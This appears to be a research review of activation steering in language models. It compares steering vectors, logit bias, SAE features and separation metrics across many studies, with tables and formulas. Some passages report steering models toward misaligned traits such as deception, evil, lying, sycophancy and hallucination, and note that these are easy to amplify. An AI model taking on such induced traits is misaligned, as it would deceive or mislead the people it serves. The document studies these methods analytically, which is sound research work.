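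Activation steering differs most from a fixed logit bias in alignment. In one example, the prompt is "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is", and the aim is to make the model answer "green". Adding the vector for "green" at the earlier word "green" had 3.2 times the effect of adding it at the end of the prompt, because the later layers passed it on in a more useful form. A fixed vector is unreliable because the later layers can also transform it differently in different contexts. In most of the models, the best directions for the same concept in two different contexts had a cosine similarity below 0.2, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

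Probes had 21% less capacity than mean differences, so they relied more on directions that the later layers don't use. When Shafran and Geva restricted the probes to high-capacity directions, steering scores improved by 17% to 118%, depending on the model, while detection accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. A judge scored passages of up to 50 tokens, so this result isn't limited to single-word answers. However, the improved probes often did no better than the mean difference.

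Other studies report the same gap between how well activations can be read and how well they can be steered. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) steered Llama 3.1 8B between conflicting instructions and found that the direction that best separated the activations was not the best one to add. In a medical task, *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) found no correlation between a probe's confidence in a case and the effect of steering on it ($r = -0.002$).

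### Is the middle of the model out of reach?

Billa explains the gap between reading and steering with three regimes. To tell them apart, Billa trained a small neural network at each layer to correct the activations before applying the logit lens. If this network cannot recover the answer, the model has not yet represented it, and no steering method can work. If the network succeeds but the plain lens fails, the information is present in a form that is not aligned with the output tokens. A mean-difference vector should fail in this case, but a nonlinear method might work. If the plain lens succeeds, a mean-difference vector should work too. On geography questions, the network recovered every answer, while the plain lens recovered at most 28%.

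Information that the plain lens misses may still be encoded linearly. When Billa trained a linear correction to the lens, geography accessibility at layer 22 rose from 26% to 70%, so a change of coordinates between layers could account for much of the gap.

Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, showed that a linear push from far back in a model can change its answer if the push has the right direction. For each word they took that word's row of the unembedding matrix, $u$, and traced it back through the later layers:

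$$\mathbf{v} = J_\ell^{\top} u$$

Murphy and Brostow use the direction at layer $\ell$ that raises a word's logit most, averaged over contexts. In one test they computed these vectors for "elephant" and "dog" in a text-only Llama model, rotated the difference into the coordinates of Qwen3-VL, a model that also reads images, and added it to the activations for a photo of a dog. The model's answer changed from "dog" to "elephant", even though they added the vector before any of the language layers. Billa's failures in the middle of the model may therefore come from the choice of vector as well as the layer. Murphy and Brostow's vector works because it is computed from an output token, so the method doesn't help with an attribute such as sycophantic agreement. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) likewise lists the Jacobian lens's focus on single tokens as a limitation.

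### Features that recognise words and features that produce them

Researchers can also steer with directions that a model uses internally, without collecting texts for a particular attribute. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that represents activations as a sum of a few features, chosen from thousands. Each feature is a direction that researchers can amplify. They usually choose a feature by looking at the texts that activate it, so they select it for what it detects.

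*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) scores features in Gemma 2 2B and 9B separately for their input and output roles. Both scores use the 20 tokens that the logit lens ranks highest for a feature. The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating words that are among these 20. The output score measures how likely the model is to produce one of the 20 when the feature is amplified after the neutral opening "In my experience,".

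Few features had both a high input score and a high output score. Features with high input scores were typically in the first half of the model, and those with high output scores were typically in the last third. A feature for "primary" in layer 8 had an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero. Amplifying it moderately had no clear effect, and amplifying it strongly produced "school school school", as if the model were continuing from the word "primary". A feature for "hair" in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. When it was amplified by a suitable amount, the model continued "She saw" with a girl in the crowd, "her hair a mess".

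When features were not selected by output score, steered texts of up to 20 tokens contained an average of 0.5 to 0.6 tokens from the steered feature's top tokens. For features with output scores of at least 0.9, the average was 1.1 to 1.4. Layer depth cannot explain all of this increase, because the average for later layers alone was about 0.8. But the test is partly circular, since the output score and the measure of success both depend on the feature's top 20 tokens.

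The AxBench comparison avoids this problem because a judge rates the steered texts, on a scale from 0 to 2, for the concept, fluency and relevance to the instruction. Keeping only features with output scores of at least 0.1 raised the average rating from 0.29 to 0.55 at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, and from 0.39 to 0.47 at layer 31. The two- to threefold gain that Arad and colleagues report is relative to the lower scores that Wu and colleagues had published. Prompting still scored higher, at about 1.07.

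Each concept in this benchmark has its own feature, so discarding a feature also discards its concept. The filter therefore leaves an easier set of concepts, which makes comparisons with other methods unfair. It is still informative, because the remaining concepts are easier to steer and their features promote related tokens. An and Han make a similar claim, but they find the tokens in labelled text rather than inside the model.

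### Stronger steering leaves fewer words

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, analysed a simplified model in which the activations go straight to the unembedding matrix and the model has learned its training data perfectly. Apart from a constant, the steering vector then changes the logit of token $v$ by $\alpha M(v)$, where

$$M(v) = \operatorname*{mean}_{c\,\in\,\text{with}} \log p(v \mid c)\;-\;\operatorname*{mean}_{c\,\in\,\text{without}} \log p(v \mid c)$$

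and $c$ ranges over contexts with and without the attribute. In this model a steering vector is therefore a score table of log-probability differences. Steering with it is the exponential tilt again, with $M(v)$ as the score.

A token becomes more likely only while its score is above the average score across tokens, weighted by their current steered probabilities. Steering raises that average, so it eventually exceeds most tokens' scores. In the following made-up example, "happy" has a score of 2, "joy" has 3 and every other token has 0.

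| Steering strength | "happy" | "joy" | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 1% | 5% |
| 1 | 20% | 14% | 34% |
| 2 | 30% | 56% | 87% |
| 3 | 16% | 83% | 99% |
| 4 | 7% | 93% | 100% |

As steering gets stronger, the probability of "happy" rises and then falls, while the concept's total probability keeps rising along an S-shaped curve. Strong steering concentrates that probability on fewer words, which helps explain why over-steered text is so repetitive.

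Taimeskhanov and colleagues also prove that, for a small push, the model's loss on ordinary text grows by $\alpha^2/2$ times the average variance of the scores. This is the same quadratic growth as for the smallest change that shifts an attribute. In a real transformer, the rescaling before the unembedding matrix adds a limit. At extreme strengths, the steering vector outweighs everything else, and the logits become the logit lens reading of that vector, regardless of the prompt.

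Tests on eleven models and twelve concepts, including joy, evil and sycophancy, mostly agreed with the theory. The probabilities of individual tokens rose and fell, while the concept usually followed an S-shaped curve. The pattern was less clean for steering in early layers and for difficult concepts such as lying. However, the judge counted a text as expressing a concept if it contained any related word, even if the text made no sense. For one model, it counted even "cold" and "sad" as signs of evil, until a stricter prompt removed most of these errors.

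The tokens that dominated at high strength are also a reason to doubt that these vectors captured character traits well. For impoliteness, they included "stupid", which a rude person might say, but also "rude" and "disrespectful", which describe such a person. The training texts probably contributed, because each was supposed to begin with a definition of the concept. For lying, the dominant tokens included "truth", "thieves" and "absurd", and using these words does not make a sentence false.

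## Are surface features always easier to steer than abstract traits?

Surface features are not always easier to steer than abstract traits. When Fan and colleagues steered three models toward 150 attributes, surface features such as emojis and capital letters had the lowest success rates, well below tones and personas. But many of the surface features tested require something that no token cue can supply, and the way the success rates are computed puts some of the others at a disadvantage. The result therefore may not contradict An and Han, even though surface features are the attributes we would expect particular tokens to mark.

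### Success rates at three levels of abstraction

Fan and colleagues divided their attributes, which they call concepts, into three groups of 50. Low-level concepts concern the form of the text, such as using emojis or answering in exactly two sentences. Mid-level concepts concern manner and organisation, such as using a formal tone or asking a clarifying question. High-level concepts are personas, topics and ways of framing a whole answer, such as responding as a lawyer or mentioning physics.

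For each concept, they built one steering vector from the difference of means and another from a linear probe. They tested the difference-of-means vector at 45 strengths and the probe vector at 18, always with the same 50 ordinary requests, such as how to make chocolate chip cookies. GPT-5-nano then judged each text as under-steered (the concept is missing), successful or over-steered. A successful text had to show the concept and still answer the prompt coherently. The table gives the percentage of successes.

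| Model | Vector | Low | Mid | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | Difference of means | 10.3 | 24.1 | 23.1 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | Probe | 6.9 | 13.2 | 12.7 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Difference of means | 12.2 | 29.7 | 27.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Probe | 14.7 | 29.8 | 26.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Difference of means | 9.2 | 20.6 | 19.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Probe | 10.4 | 24.5 | 21.8 |

Low-level concepts have the lowest rate in every row, usually about half that of the other two groups. But mid-level concepts do slightly better than high-level ones throughout, so abstraction alone doesn't explain the pattern.

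Fan and colleagues excluded every prompt-concept pair where the unsteered answer already showed the concept. This is sensible and probably doesn't create the gap. The overall success rates are slightly closer to the low-level rate than they would be if the groups had equal weight, so most of the exclusions must have involved mid- and high-level concepts. The excluded pairs were the ones in which the concept suited the prompt best.

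### Narrow ranges of useful strength

The rates appear to be averages over all the strengths tested, including those too weak to do anything and those strong enough to ruin the text. That would explain why even the best rate is below 30%. The rates would then depend both on how often steering works at a good strength and on how many of the tested strengths are good.

Suppose steering toward emojis works on 90% of prompts at 6 of the 45 strengths, while steering toward a persona works on 60% of prompts at 22 of them, and neither works at any other strength. Averaged over all 45 strengths, the success rate is 12% for emojis and 29% for the persona. The table would therefore rank emojis far behind the persona, even though emojis would be easier to steer for anyone who tuned the strength.

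Fan and colleagues found that some concepts go from under-steered to over-steered within a small range of strengths, while others change gradually. One reason may be that the vectors differ in length, as they did in Billa's tests.

A search for the best strength would separate the two quantities. Fan and colleagues ran one, but they split the results by whether their predictor had seen the concept in training, not by level. The predictor, SteerBoost, is a set of decision trees that compares the activations with and without steering at several layers over the first six tokens. It predicts which of the three outcomes a full text will have, with a macro-F1 (an average accuracy score across the outcomes, where 1 is perfect) of about 0.8 on familiar concepts and 0.7 on new ones. Trying the 20 most promising strengths for each prompt recovered about 98% of the successes of an exhaustive search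 while generating about 11% as many tokens.

In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) steered Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B toward 36 style traits, tuning each trait separately. They chose between two layers and looked for the steering strength that expressed the trait most strongly while keeping average coherence at 75 out of 100 or higher. Six traits were among the ten best on both models: bullet points, step-by-step structure, capitals for emphasis, rhetorical questions, formal tone and informal tone. The traits among the ten worst on both were tweet style, the third person, a question-and-answer structure, rhyme, conditional expressions and screenplay format.

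With tuning, bullet points and capitals can be steered about as well as a formal tone, while other features of form remain among the hardest to steer. Subbiah and colleagues suggest that the easy traits are common in the models' usual writing and affect the whole text. But rhyme matters mainly at the ends of lines.

These rankings describe the best case, because the test questions were of the same kind as those used for tuning. When Subbiah and colleagues applied the vectors to summaries and emails, tweet style became much stronger on both models, while second-person narration and headers became weaker. They used a different judge and scale for those tasks, so some of the change may be due to measurement. Even so, it isn't safe to assume that any of these rankings is a fixed property of the traits.

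### A surface feature is not the same thing as a token cue

A surface feature is a property that can be checked from a text's form without understanding its meaning. Some surface features have no useful token cue, while some abstract attributes have excellent ones. The examples below come from Fan and colleagues' list of concepts. Fan and colleagues did not measure token cues, so the last two columns are an informal assessment.

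| Concept | Level | Tokens that mark it | What a successful text needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emojis | Low | Any emoji | An emoji or two |
| All capitals | Low | Words in capitals | Capitals in every word |
| Exactly three bullet points | Low | The bullet | Three bullets and no fourth |
| Explicit politeness | Mid | "please", "thank you" | One or two such phrases |
| Mentions cooking | High | "recipe", "bake" | One relevant word |
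| Persona of a sceptical reviewer | High | Many weak cues | A consistent attitude |

Thirteen of the 50 high-level concepts require only that the response mention something, such as music, climate change or a named country, and a single word can be enough. Comparing attributes by level of abstraction therefore puts some of those with the strongest cues in the "abstract" group, and we can't use the comparison to determine whether strong cues make steering easier.

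The low-level group also mixes concepts that one token can satisfy with concepts that restrict every token. At least seven restrict every token: upper case, lower case, answers in Chinese, answers in Japanese, answers in Korean, no punctuation, and only ASCII characters (the basic set used for plain English text).

A feature that has to appear only once can be much easier to steer than one that has to hold for every word. Suppose an answer has 100 words, and steering gives the model a 2% chance of adding an emoji after each word. About 87% of answers will contain at least one emoji. If steering instead gives each word a 98% chance of being in capitals, only 13% of answers will be entirely in capitals, because a single lapse is enough to fail. This calculation treats the words as independent, which is too pessimistic for a real model, because a text that begins in capitals tends to continue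 in them.

Exact counts are surface features, but they are hard to steer. The fourth bullet is the same token as the third, so to get exactly three, a push toward bullets has to stop, or even reverse, after the third. A constant vector cannot do that by itself. Fan and colleagues say that steering a model to write exactly three bullet points seems impossible, while steering it toward a consistently formal tone is often very easy.

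### Constant vectors and single markers

Emojis may be harder to steer than this account predicts. Although one emoji is enough, a constant vector pushes toward them at every position, including the middle of a phrase. This helps with a formal tone, which should run through the whole text, but an emoji is needed in only one or two places. A push strong enough to produce it there may produce a string of emojis elsewhere.

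Heyman and Vandeputte tested whether steering more strongly at some tokens than at others helps. Their method learns to imitate the effect of a prompt, and sets the strength at each token from the activations there. On formatting instructions such as "wrap the output in JSON", which a script can check, Phi-3 Mini complied 11.9% of the time without steering or an instruction. It complied 11.6% of the time with a constant vector at one layer, and 62.8% with token-specific strengths. With the instruction in the prompt, it complied 72.5% of the time.

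The gap was much smaller for three personality traits: evil, sycophancy and hallucination. On Llama 3.2 3B, with steering strengths chosen to give the same coherence, the best constant vector at one layer scored 79.3 out of 100 and the token-specific version scored 91.1.

This fits the idea that formatting needs steering at the right tokens, but there are two complications. Heyman and Vandeputte tuned the strength for the personality traits but fixed it at 1 for formatting, which may have been a poor choice for the constant vector. Constant vectors at every layer also reached 61.9% on Phi-3, almost as much as token-specific strengths at one layer, so later layers can sometimes turn uniform steering into steering at the right tokens. On Gemma 2 2B, constant vectors at every layer reached only 36.9%, compared with 54.9% for token-specific strengths at one layer.

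Targets that consist of a single marker are the hardest case for the token-cue account. In *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) stated each goal at three levels of detail. For enthusiasm, the broad goal was to sound enthusiastic, the intermediate goal was to use celebratory emphasis, and the narrow goal was to include the word "hooray". For redundancy, the narrow goal was to include the characters "(i.e.,". A judge scored how well each text expressed the goal from 0 to 4. The table shows the scores for Gemma 2 9B.

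| Domain | Method | Broad | Intermediate | Narrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Difference of means | 2.79 | 2.83 | 0.07 |
| Sentiment | Prompt | 2.87 | 3.15 | 2.57 |
| Language features | Difference of means | 3.12 | 2.70 | 0.14 |
| Language features | Prompt | 2.53 | 2.84 | 2.85 |
| Personality | Difference of means | 3.16 | 3.17 | 0.05 |
| Personality | Prompt | 2.57 | 3.02 | 2.87 |

Steering toward the use of the word "hooray" almost always failed, even though the word itself is the strongest possible cue for that target. A large enough logit bias on "hooray" would certainly produce it, though perhaps where it doesn't fit. The failure must therefore come from how the steering vector represents the target.

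The vector probably contains very little of the marker. Xu and colleagues built it from pairs of answers that differ in as few words as possible. If the averages run over all the tokens of an answer, as they usually do, a marker that occurs once among dozens of tokens barely changes them. Increasing the strength doesn't seem to help. For 18 of the 24 narrow targets on Gemma, the best strength found was 1, the lowest value they list, which suggests that stronger steering only made the results worse.

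A vector trained with RePS, which aims to make the model more likely to give the matching answer than the other one, did better than this at the same layer. It scored between 1.65 and 2.34 on the narrow targets, depending on the domain, but prompting scored higher in all three domains.

### Where the vector comes from and where it enters

Another way to steer toward a word is to build the vector from a request for it. Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, compared prompts with and without an instruction to include a particular word. They recorded the activations at the last token of each prompt, before the model had written anything. Twenty examples per word were enough to make the models use the requested words noticeably more often. Such a vector may represent the intention to use a word, which later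 computation can carry out where the word fits.

A steering vector can depend heavily on the tokens in its instruction. When Stolfo and colleagues built vectors from requests to avoid a word, the vectors made that word more likely. To exclude a word, subtracting the vector for including it worked much better.

They also chose the layer separately for each instruction, which on Phi-3 Mini ranged from layer 16 for answering in German to layer 28 for bullet lists and all capitals. The capitals vector at layer 28 most strongly promotes fragments such as "PRO" and "TH" and the words "FOR" and "AND", so it acts rather like a logit bias toward capitals. The lower-case vector, at layer 18, promotes "lower" and "lowest", which are words about the format more than examples of it. This vector still improved compliance considerably, even though lower case restricts every token. Across all the formatting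 instructions, however, steering raised accuracy only from about 10% to about 30%.

Steering can look impossible when it is applied at the wrong layer, as in Billa's failures in the middle of the model, but middle layers sometimes work for steering toward a word. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) steers Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B to replace one word with another from the same area of meaning. It reports that a contrast between activations in a middle layer had about three times the effect of a simple difference between the words' input embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer, and disturbed the text far less. Activation steering can therefore target single words if the contrast isolates them well.

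### Personality traits and public figures

Bas and Novak (2025) also found in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* that abstract traits can be easy to steer, but their most demanding targets were the hardest to steer toward. They steered Llama 3.1 8B toward 50 behaviours with difference-of-means vectors at layer 15. GPT-4.1 scored each text from 0 to 100 for how strongly it showed the target behaviour.

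| Category | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviours, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Personas, such as a pirate or a vegan advocate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Their remaining category, style and format, varied widely. Double spacing responded well to steering, while capital letters often did worse than with a prompt.

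Bas and Novak conclude that steering can change a model's dispositions but can't supply the knowledge that an impersonation requires. The model must already have most of that knowledge, because a prompt brings it out, but steering with a single vector fails to retrieve it. The token-cue account also has trouble explaining why steering worked better for personality traits than for impersonations, since a pirate has a much more distinctive vocabulary than an agreeable person.

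The low quality of the steered texts weakens both conclusions. Averaged over all trials, they scored 49.3 for coherence and 44.0 for relevance to the question, while prompted texts scored about 88 and about 80. Bas and Novak scored traits separately from coherence and relevance, so a text could receive a high trait score while making little sense. An incoherent outburst can still seem neurotic, but an imitation of Marie Curie needs connected statements that fit her life. Many of the texts behind the 90.8 score might count as over-steered by Fan and colleagues' criterion.

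The same problem affects the result for misaligned behaviours. Steering raised the hallucination score by over 60 points relative to prompting, and Bas and Novak take this as a sign that such failures are easy to amplify. But text that no longer addresses the question is likely to contain false statements, and the judge may have counted these as hallucination.

The paper also gives two conflicting rankings. In the results, personality traits score highest and personas trail them by more than 20 points. In an earlier passage on steering strength, personas and style cues reach the highest peaks, while personality traits and misaligned behaviours "peak lower and decay earlier". A category's peak cannot be lower than its average in the same experiment, so both rankings could be true only if the experiments differed, for example in the strengths used. The paper does not explain the discrepancy.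 The poor result for public figures is the safest of the category findings because it is the only one that appears in both accounts.

### The missing link between separation and success

Bas and Novak also tested whether a larger separation between the positive and negative examples predicts better steering. Across the 50 behaviours, the correlation between this separation and the average trait score was −0.045 ($p = 0.756$), and the rank correlation was −0.122. With so few behaviours, the data are compatible with true correlations from about −0.32 to 0.24, so a strong positive relationship is unlikely but a weak one is possible.

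However, it is unclear what the paper measured. It introduces separation as the difference between average activations, but describes the statistical test as using the difference in trait expression between the two sets of examples. That sounds like a difference between the judge's scores for the texts. If so, the result shows only that more extreme examples don't produce better vectors, and activation separability remains untested.

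Bas and Novak's experiment with different amounts of data suggests why the raw distance between activations might be misleading. As they added examples, the difference between the averages shrank, but steering improved and worked at higher strengths. Chance differences between examples add length to a vector built from a small sample, and averaging over more examples removes them, so a long vector can be a sign of too little data. Bas and Novak show this pattern for the vegan persona, and it may not hold equally for all behaviours.

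### How much of this contradicts the token-cue result?

An and Han compared classes of the same attribute, such as Polite and Neutral, and biased the logits directly. Fan and colleagues compared unrelated attributes and changed the activations, so both findings could be right. Elementary text may be easier to produce than Intermediate text because its words are more distinctive, and an emoji may still be harder to produce with a steering vector than a formal tone.

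The two experiments also score broken text differently. With DLM-SWAI, accuracy kept rising even as the text broke down. The emoji rate would presumably have kept rising with strength too if Fan and colleagues had counted every text containing an emoji as a success. Under their stricter rule, an attribute scores lower if the strength that produces its marker is close to the strength that ruins the answer.

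A fair test would apply a logit bias and a steering vector to the same attributes, tune both methods for each attribute, and hold their outputs to the same standard of coherence. The attributes should vary independently in how strong their token cues are and in whether a text needs the cue once, throughout, or a fixed number of times. If the explanation above is right, the logit bias should work clearly better for single markers such as "hooray", and neither method should reliably produce exactly three bullet points without a way to count them. Results for personas are harder to predict. Both methods could use a persona's many weak cues, but a convincing persona also requires content that fits the question.

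## Does separation between activations predict whether steering will work?

Separation predicts how well steering works for vectors built from multiple-choice questions. The further apart the activations with and without a behaviour are, relative to their spread, the more the vector changes the model's answers. However, part of this relationship may only reflect how much each vector shifts the activations, and a test on free text found no relationship.

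### The same datasets are hard for different models

In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) steered two chat models, Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B, on 40 multiple-choice datasets, most of which test a single trait or opinion. In a dataset on short-sightedness, for example, the model chooses between 10 dollars now and 100 dollars in a week. To build the steering vector, they ran each question twice, once with the letter of the short-sighted answer appended and once with the letter of the other answer. They recorded the activations at the letter each time and averaged the differences across questions. They randomised which letter went with which answer so that the vector would not just encode "A" versus "B".

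They measured the result by the difference between two logits:

$$m = z(y^+) - z(y^-)$$

Here $y^+$ is the answer that shows the behaviour and $y^-$ is the other answer. Tan and colleagues averaged $m$ over the test questions at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line, whose slope is the dataset's steerability. With a slope of 2, each unit of strength multiplies the odds of $y^+$ by about 7.

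Steerability varied widely between datasets, but datasets that were easy to steer in one model were mostly easy in the other. The rank correlation between the two models was 0.77, or 0.59 when additional instructions changed the prompts. Tan and colleagues concluded that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset. But a dataset combines a behaviour with a particular set of questions, and either could make steering difficult.

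The effect of steering also varied between questions, and in several datasets it moved almost half of the answers in the wrong direction. Some of this variation came from the answer token. Vectors tended to work better when the target answer was "Yes" than when it was "No". In some datasets they worked better for "A" and in others for "B", although the training examples were balanced.

### Measuring separation

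Later studies tried to predict steerability from the activations used to build the vector. One measure, the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), divides the squared length of the steering vector by the combined variance of the two groups of activations in all directions.

The discriminability index $d'$ considers only the spread along the steering vector. One projects every activation onto the vector, which leaves a single number per example, and computes

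$$d' = \frac{|m^+ - m^-|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(s_+^2 + s_-^2\right)}}$$

where $m^+$ and $m^-$ are the means of these numbers in the two groups and $s_+^2$ and $s_-^2$ are their variances. If both groups follow normal distributions with the same variance, a $d'$ of 1 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.76 and a $d'$ of 2 to 0.92.

Directional agreement uses the pairs. Each question $i$ gives a difference $\Delta_i$ between its activations with the two answers, and the measure is the average cosine similarity between these differences and the steering vector:

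$$\bar{c} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\mathbf{v}^{\top}\Delta_i}{\|\mathbf{v}\|\,\|\Delta_i\|}$$

It equals 1 if every pair differs in the same direction, and it is close to 0 if the pairs differ in unrelated directions.

The table shows how these measures can disagree. Each made-up dataset has two questions, and each activation has two entries. Each arrow points from the activation without the behaviour to the activation with it.

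| Dataset | Question 1 | Question 2 | SNR | $d'$ | Directional agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | (−1, 3) → (3, 3) | (1, −3) → (5, −3) | 0.8 | 4.0 | 1.00 |
| Q | (−1, 3) → (5, −3) | (1, −3) → (3, 3) | 0.8 | 4.0 | 0.51 |
| R | (−3, 1) → (1, 1) | (3, −1) → (7, −1) | 0.8 | 1.3 | 1.00 |

The steering vector is (4, 0) in every row. In R, the activations vary mainly along that vector, so the groups overlap and $d'$ is low. The SNR stays the same because it ignores the direction of the spread. Q has the same four points as P but pairs them differently, which changes only the directional agreement. Since P and Q have the same steering vector, steering a given model with either one must produce the same results. Low directional agreement therefore cannot itself make a vector fail, although it may result from something that does.

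### Answers that move the wrong way

In *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) steered Llama 2 7B on 36 of these multiple-choice datasets. They built each vector from 250 questions, tested it on 500 others, and tried seven ways of writing the training prompts. Some versions added an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, some added five worked examples, and some appended the answer letter.

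All seven versions moved the average answer in the intended direction, but each also moved between 29% and 43% of individual answers the wrong way. This share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets. On the six most steerable datasets, steering raised the logit difference by an average of 2.1 to 3.2, which multiplies the odds of the target answer by about 8 to 23, but 10% to 23% of answers still moved the wrong way.

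Both directional agreement and $d'$ predicted which datasets would steer well. Datasets with high values had larger average effects and fewer reversals. In the most steerable datasets, the two groups of activations formed separate clusters along the steering vector, while in the least steerable ones they overlapped heavily.

Braun extended this work in a master's thesis published in February 2026, also measuring $d'$ along directions learned by two standard classifiers, logistic regression and linear discriminant analysis. Separation along the steering vector correlated significantly with separation along the logistic regression direction, but not with separation along the discriminant analysis direction. Braun concludes that separation predicts steering whichever direction is used to measure it, but the discriminant analysis result gives some reason for doubt.

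The classifiers separated the two groups almost completely even for the least steerable datasets. This is expected because Braun trained them on the same 1,000 activations that the plots show, and each activation has 4,096 entries. When each example has more entries than there are examples, a linear classifier can nearly always separate two groups perfectly, even if the labels are random. So finding a direction that separates the groups is not evidence that a behaviour is steerable.

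### Separation and the length of the push

Directional agreement is closely tied to the length of the steering vector. If all the differences $\Delta_i$ have the same length $r$, the formula simplifies, because the average of $\mathbf{v}^{\top}\Delta_i$ is $\|\mathbf{v}\|^2$:

$$\bar{c} = \frac{\|\mathbf{v}\|^2}{\|\mathbf{v}\|\, r} = \frac{\|\mathbf{v}\|}{r}$$

Differences that point in different directions partly cancel in the average and leave a short vector. Braun found that the typical difference was about twice as long as the steering vector in the most steerable datasets and more than four times as long in the least steerable ones. By the formula, directional agreement is about 0.5 in the most steerable datasets and below 0.25 in the least steerable. The individual differences were similar in length across datasets, if anything slightly longer in the steerable ones.

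At a steering strength of 1, the hardest datasets therefore received less than half as strong a push as the easiest ones. Since steerability is the change per unit of strength, doubling a vector's length roughly doubles its steerability, even if its direction stays the same. DLM-SWAI had the same problem.

The vector's length probably doesn't explain the whole result. For a small push, doubling the vector doubles the effect on each answer without changing its sign, so the share of answers that move the wrong way should stay about the same. But this share also fell as agreement and separation rose, probably because a single vector is wrong for fewer questions when the direction that matters varies less between them.

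Changing the training prompts comes closest to an experiment. Adding instructions or worked examples to them greatly raised directional agreement. For some of these prompts, vectors from only 10 pairs were almost identical to vectors from 500. Yet these vectors did not steer better, and the same datasets stayed easy or hard to steer. A plausible reason is that adding the same instruction to every question adds much the same difference to every pair, regardless of the behaviour. Directional agreement may therefore help compare datasets that use the same prompt format, but raising it is not a way to improve a vector. However, Braun tested every vector on the original question format, which may have favoured vectors built from that format.

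### Six models and 38 datasets

Bhattarai and Alhanai tested whether the relationship holds more widely. They used two models from each of the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Of their 38 multiple-choice datasets, 26 concern personas, 5 truthfulness and 7 safety. They built a vector at every layer from half of each dataset and measured steerability on the other half. The table shows how strongly four measures correlate with steerability.

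| Measure | Range over the six models | After controlling for layer | After controlling for dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNR | 0.69 to 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Directional agreement | 0.63 to 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Manifold capacity | 0.47 to 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| Intrinsic dimension | 0.16 to 0.39 | 0.07 | 0.33 |

Manifold capacity is high if the two groups stay linearly separable when projected onto only a few random dimensions. Intrinsic dimension estimates in how many independent ways the differences vary. Neither measure predicts steering as well as the simpler SNR.

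Separation and steerability both change from layer to layer, so they could correlate across all layers even if separation were useless for comparing behaviours. To rule this out, controlling for layer removes each layer's average and compares datasets at the same depth. Controlling for dataset compares layers within a dataset. The SNR correlation hardly changes under either control, although the rank correlation falls to 0.56 when the dataset is held fixed. The SNR is therefore a better guide to which behaviour to steer than to which layer to choose. The correlation also holds within each family of datasets, at 0.58 to 0.81 for personas and higher for most models on truthfulness and safety.

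The estimates are less precise than they look because each combination of dataset and layer counts as one observation, even though neighbouring layers have similar activations. This gives more than 1,000 observations per model. For Llama 3.2 3B, Bhattarai and Alhanai report a correlation of 0.75 with a 95% interval of 0.70 to 0.79. If each dataset counted only once, the interval would be about 0.57 to 0.86. The correlation would still be clearly positive, but the interval would be too wide to rank the SNR above directional agreement with any confidence.

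These vectors also kept their original lengths, so steering strength varied here too. For the persona datasets, squared length alone correlated with steerability at 0.60 to 0.72 on the Qwen and Gemma models. Dividing squared length by the spread improved the prediction on five of the six models, including Llama 3.1 8B, where the correlation rose from −0.03 to 0.70. Length alone therefore cannot explain the result, but repeating the experiment with vectors of equal length would show how much it contributes.

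### Does separation show that the vector found the right direction?

Bhattarai and Alhanai suggest that a high SNR means the steering vector is close to the direction in which the model represents the behaviour. Nobody knows that direction in a real model, so they tested the idea on artificial activations. Each activation was the sum of one target direction and 20 to 120 background directions chosen at random from a much larger set. On average, the target direction was slightly stronger in the positive examples than in the negative ones.

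They built each vector from 400 pairs of examples and measured its cosine similarity $\pi$ with the target direction. Across 6,000 runs, the rank correlation between $\pi$ and the SNR was 0.91. The number of active background directions correlated much more weakly with the SNR (−0.33), and the overlap between directions did not correlate with it.

A correlation this high follows almost directly from the set-up. An average over $n$ examples still contains some random background. If the groups differ by $D$ along the target direction and their total variances add up to $T$, this leftover noise adds about $T/n$ to the squared length of the steering vector, nearly all of it at right angles to the target. This gives

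$$\pi^2 \approx \frac{D^2}{D^2 + T/n} \approx 1 - \frac{1}{n\cdot\mathrm{SNR}}$$

With $n$ fixed at 400, $\pi$ rises whenever the SNR does, and only chance keeps the rank correlation below 1. With 20 background directions, the formula gives $\pi$ values of about 0.2 for the smallest difference tested and about 0.85 for the largest.

This kind of noise is probably not what makes real behaviours hard to steer. With 500 examples, the formula gives a $\pi$ of 0.99 even when the SNR is only 0.1. Braun also found that vectors from different random samples of 200 to 500 questions were almost identical, with cosine similarities above 0.99. If such a vector points in the wrong direction, the error must be systematic, and the artificial data contained no systematic errors.

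Systematic errors are easy to introduce. *AutoLexSteer* warns that positive and negative examples often differ in length, syntax, answer format and shared words as well as in the intended concept. If every positive example were longer than its partner, the vector would partly encode length. This could raise the SNR even though the vector would be further from the right direction.

It is also unclear whether a behaviour has a single correct direction. Vectors from Braun's seven prompt versions steered about equally well, even though some pairs were nearly perpendicular, with cosine similarities as low as 0.07. Braun interprets the vectors as different linear approximations of something nonlinear in the model.

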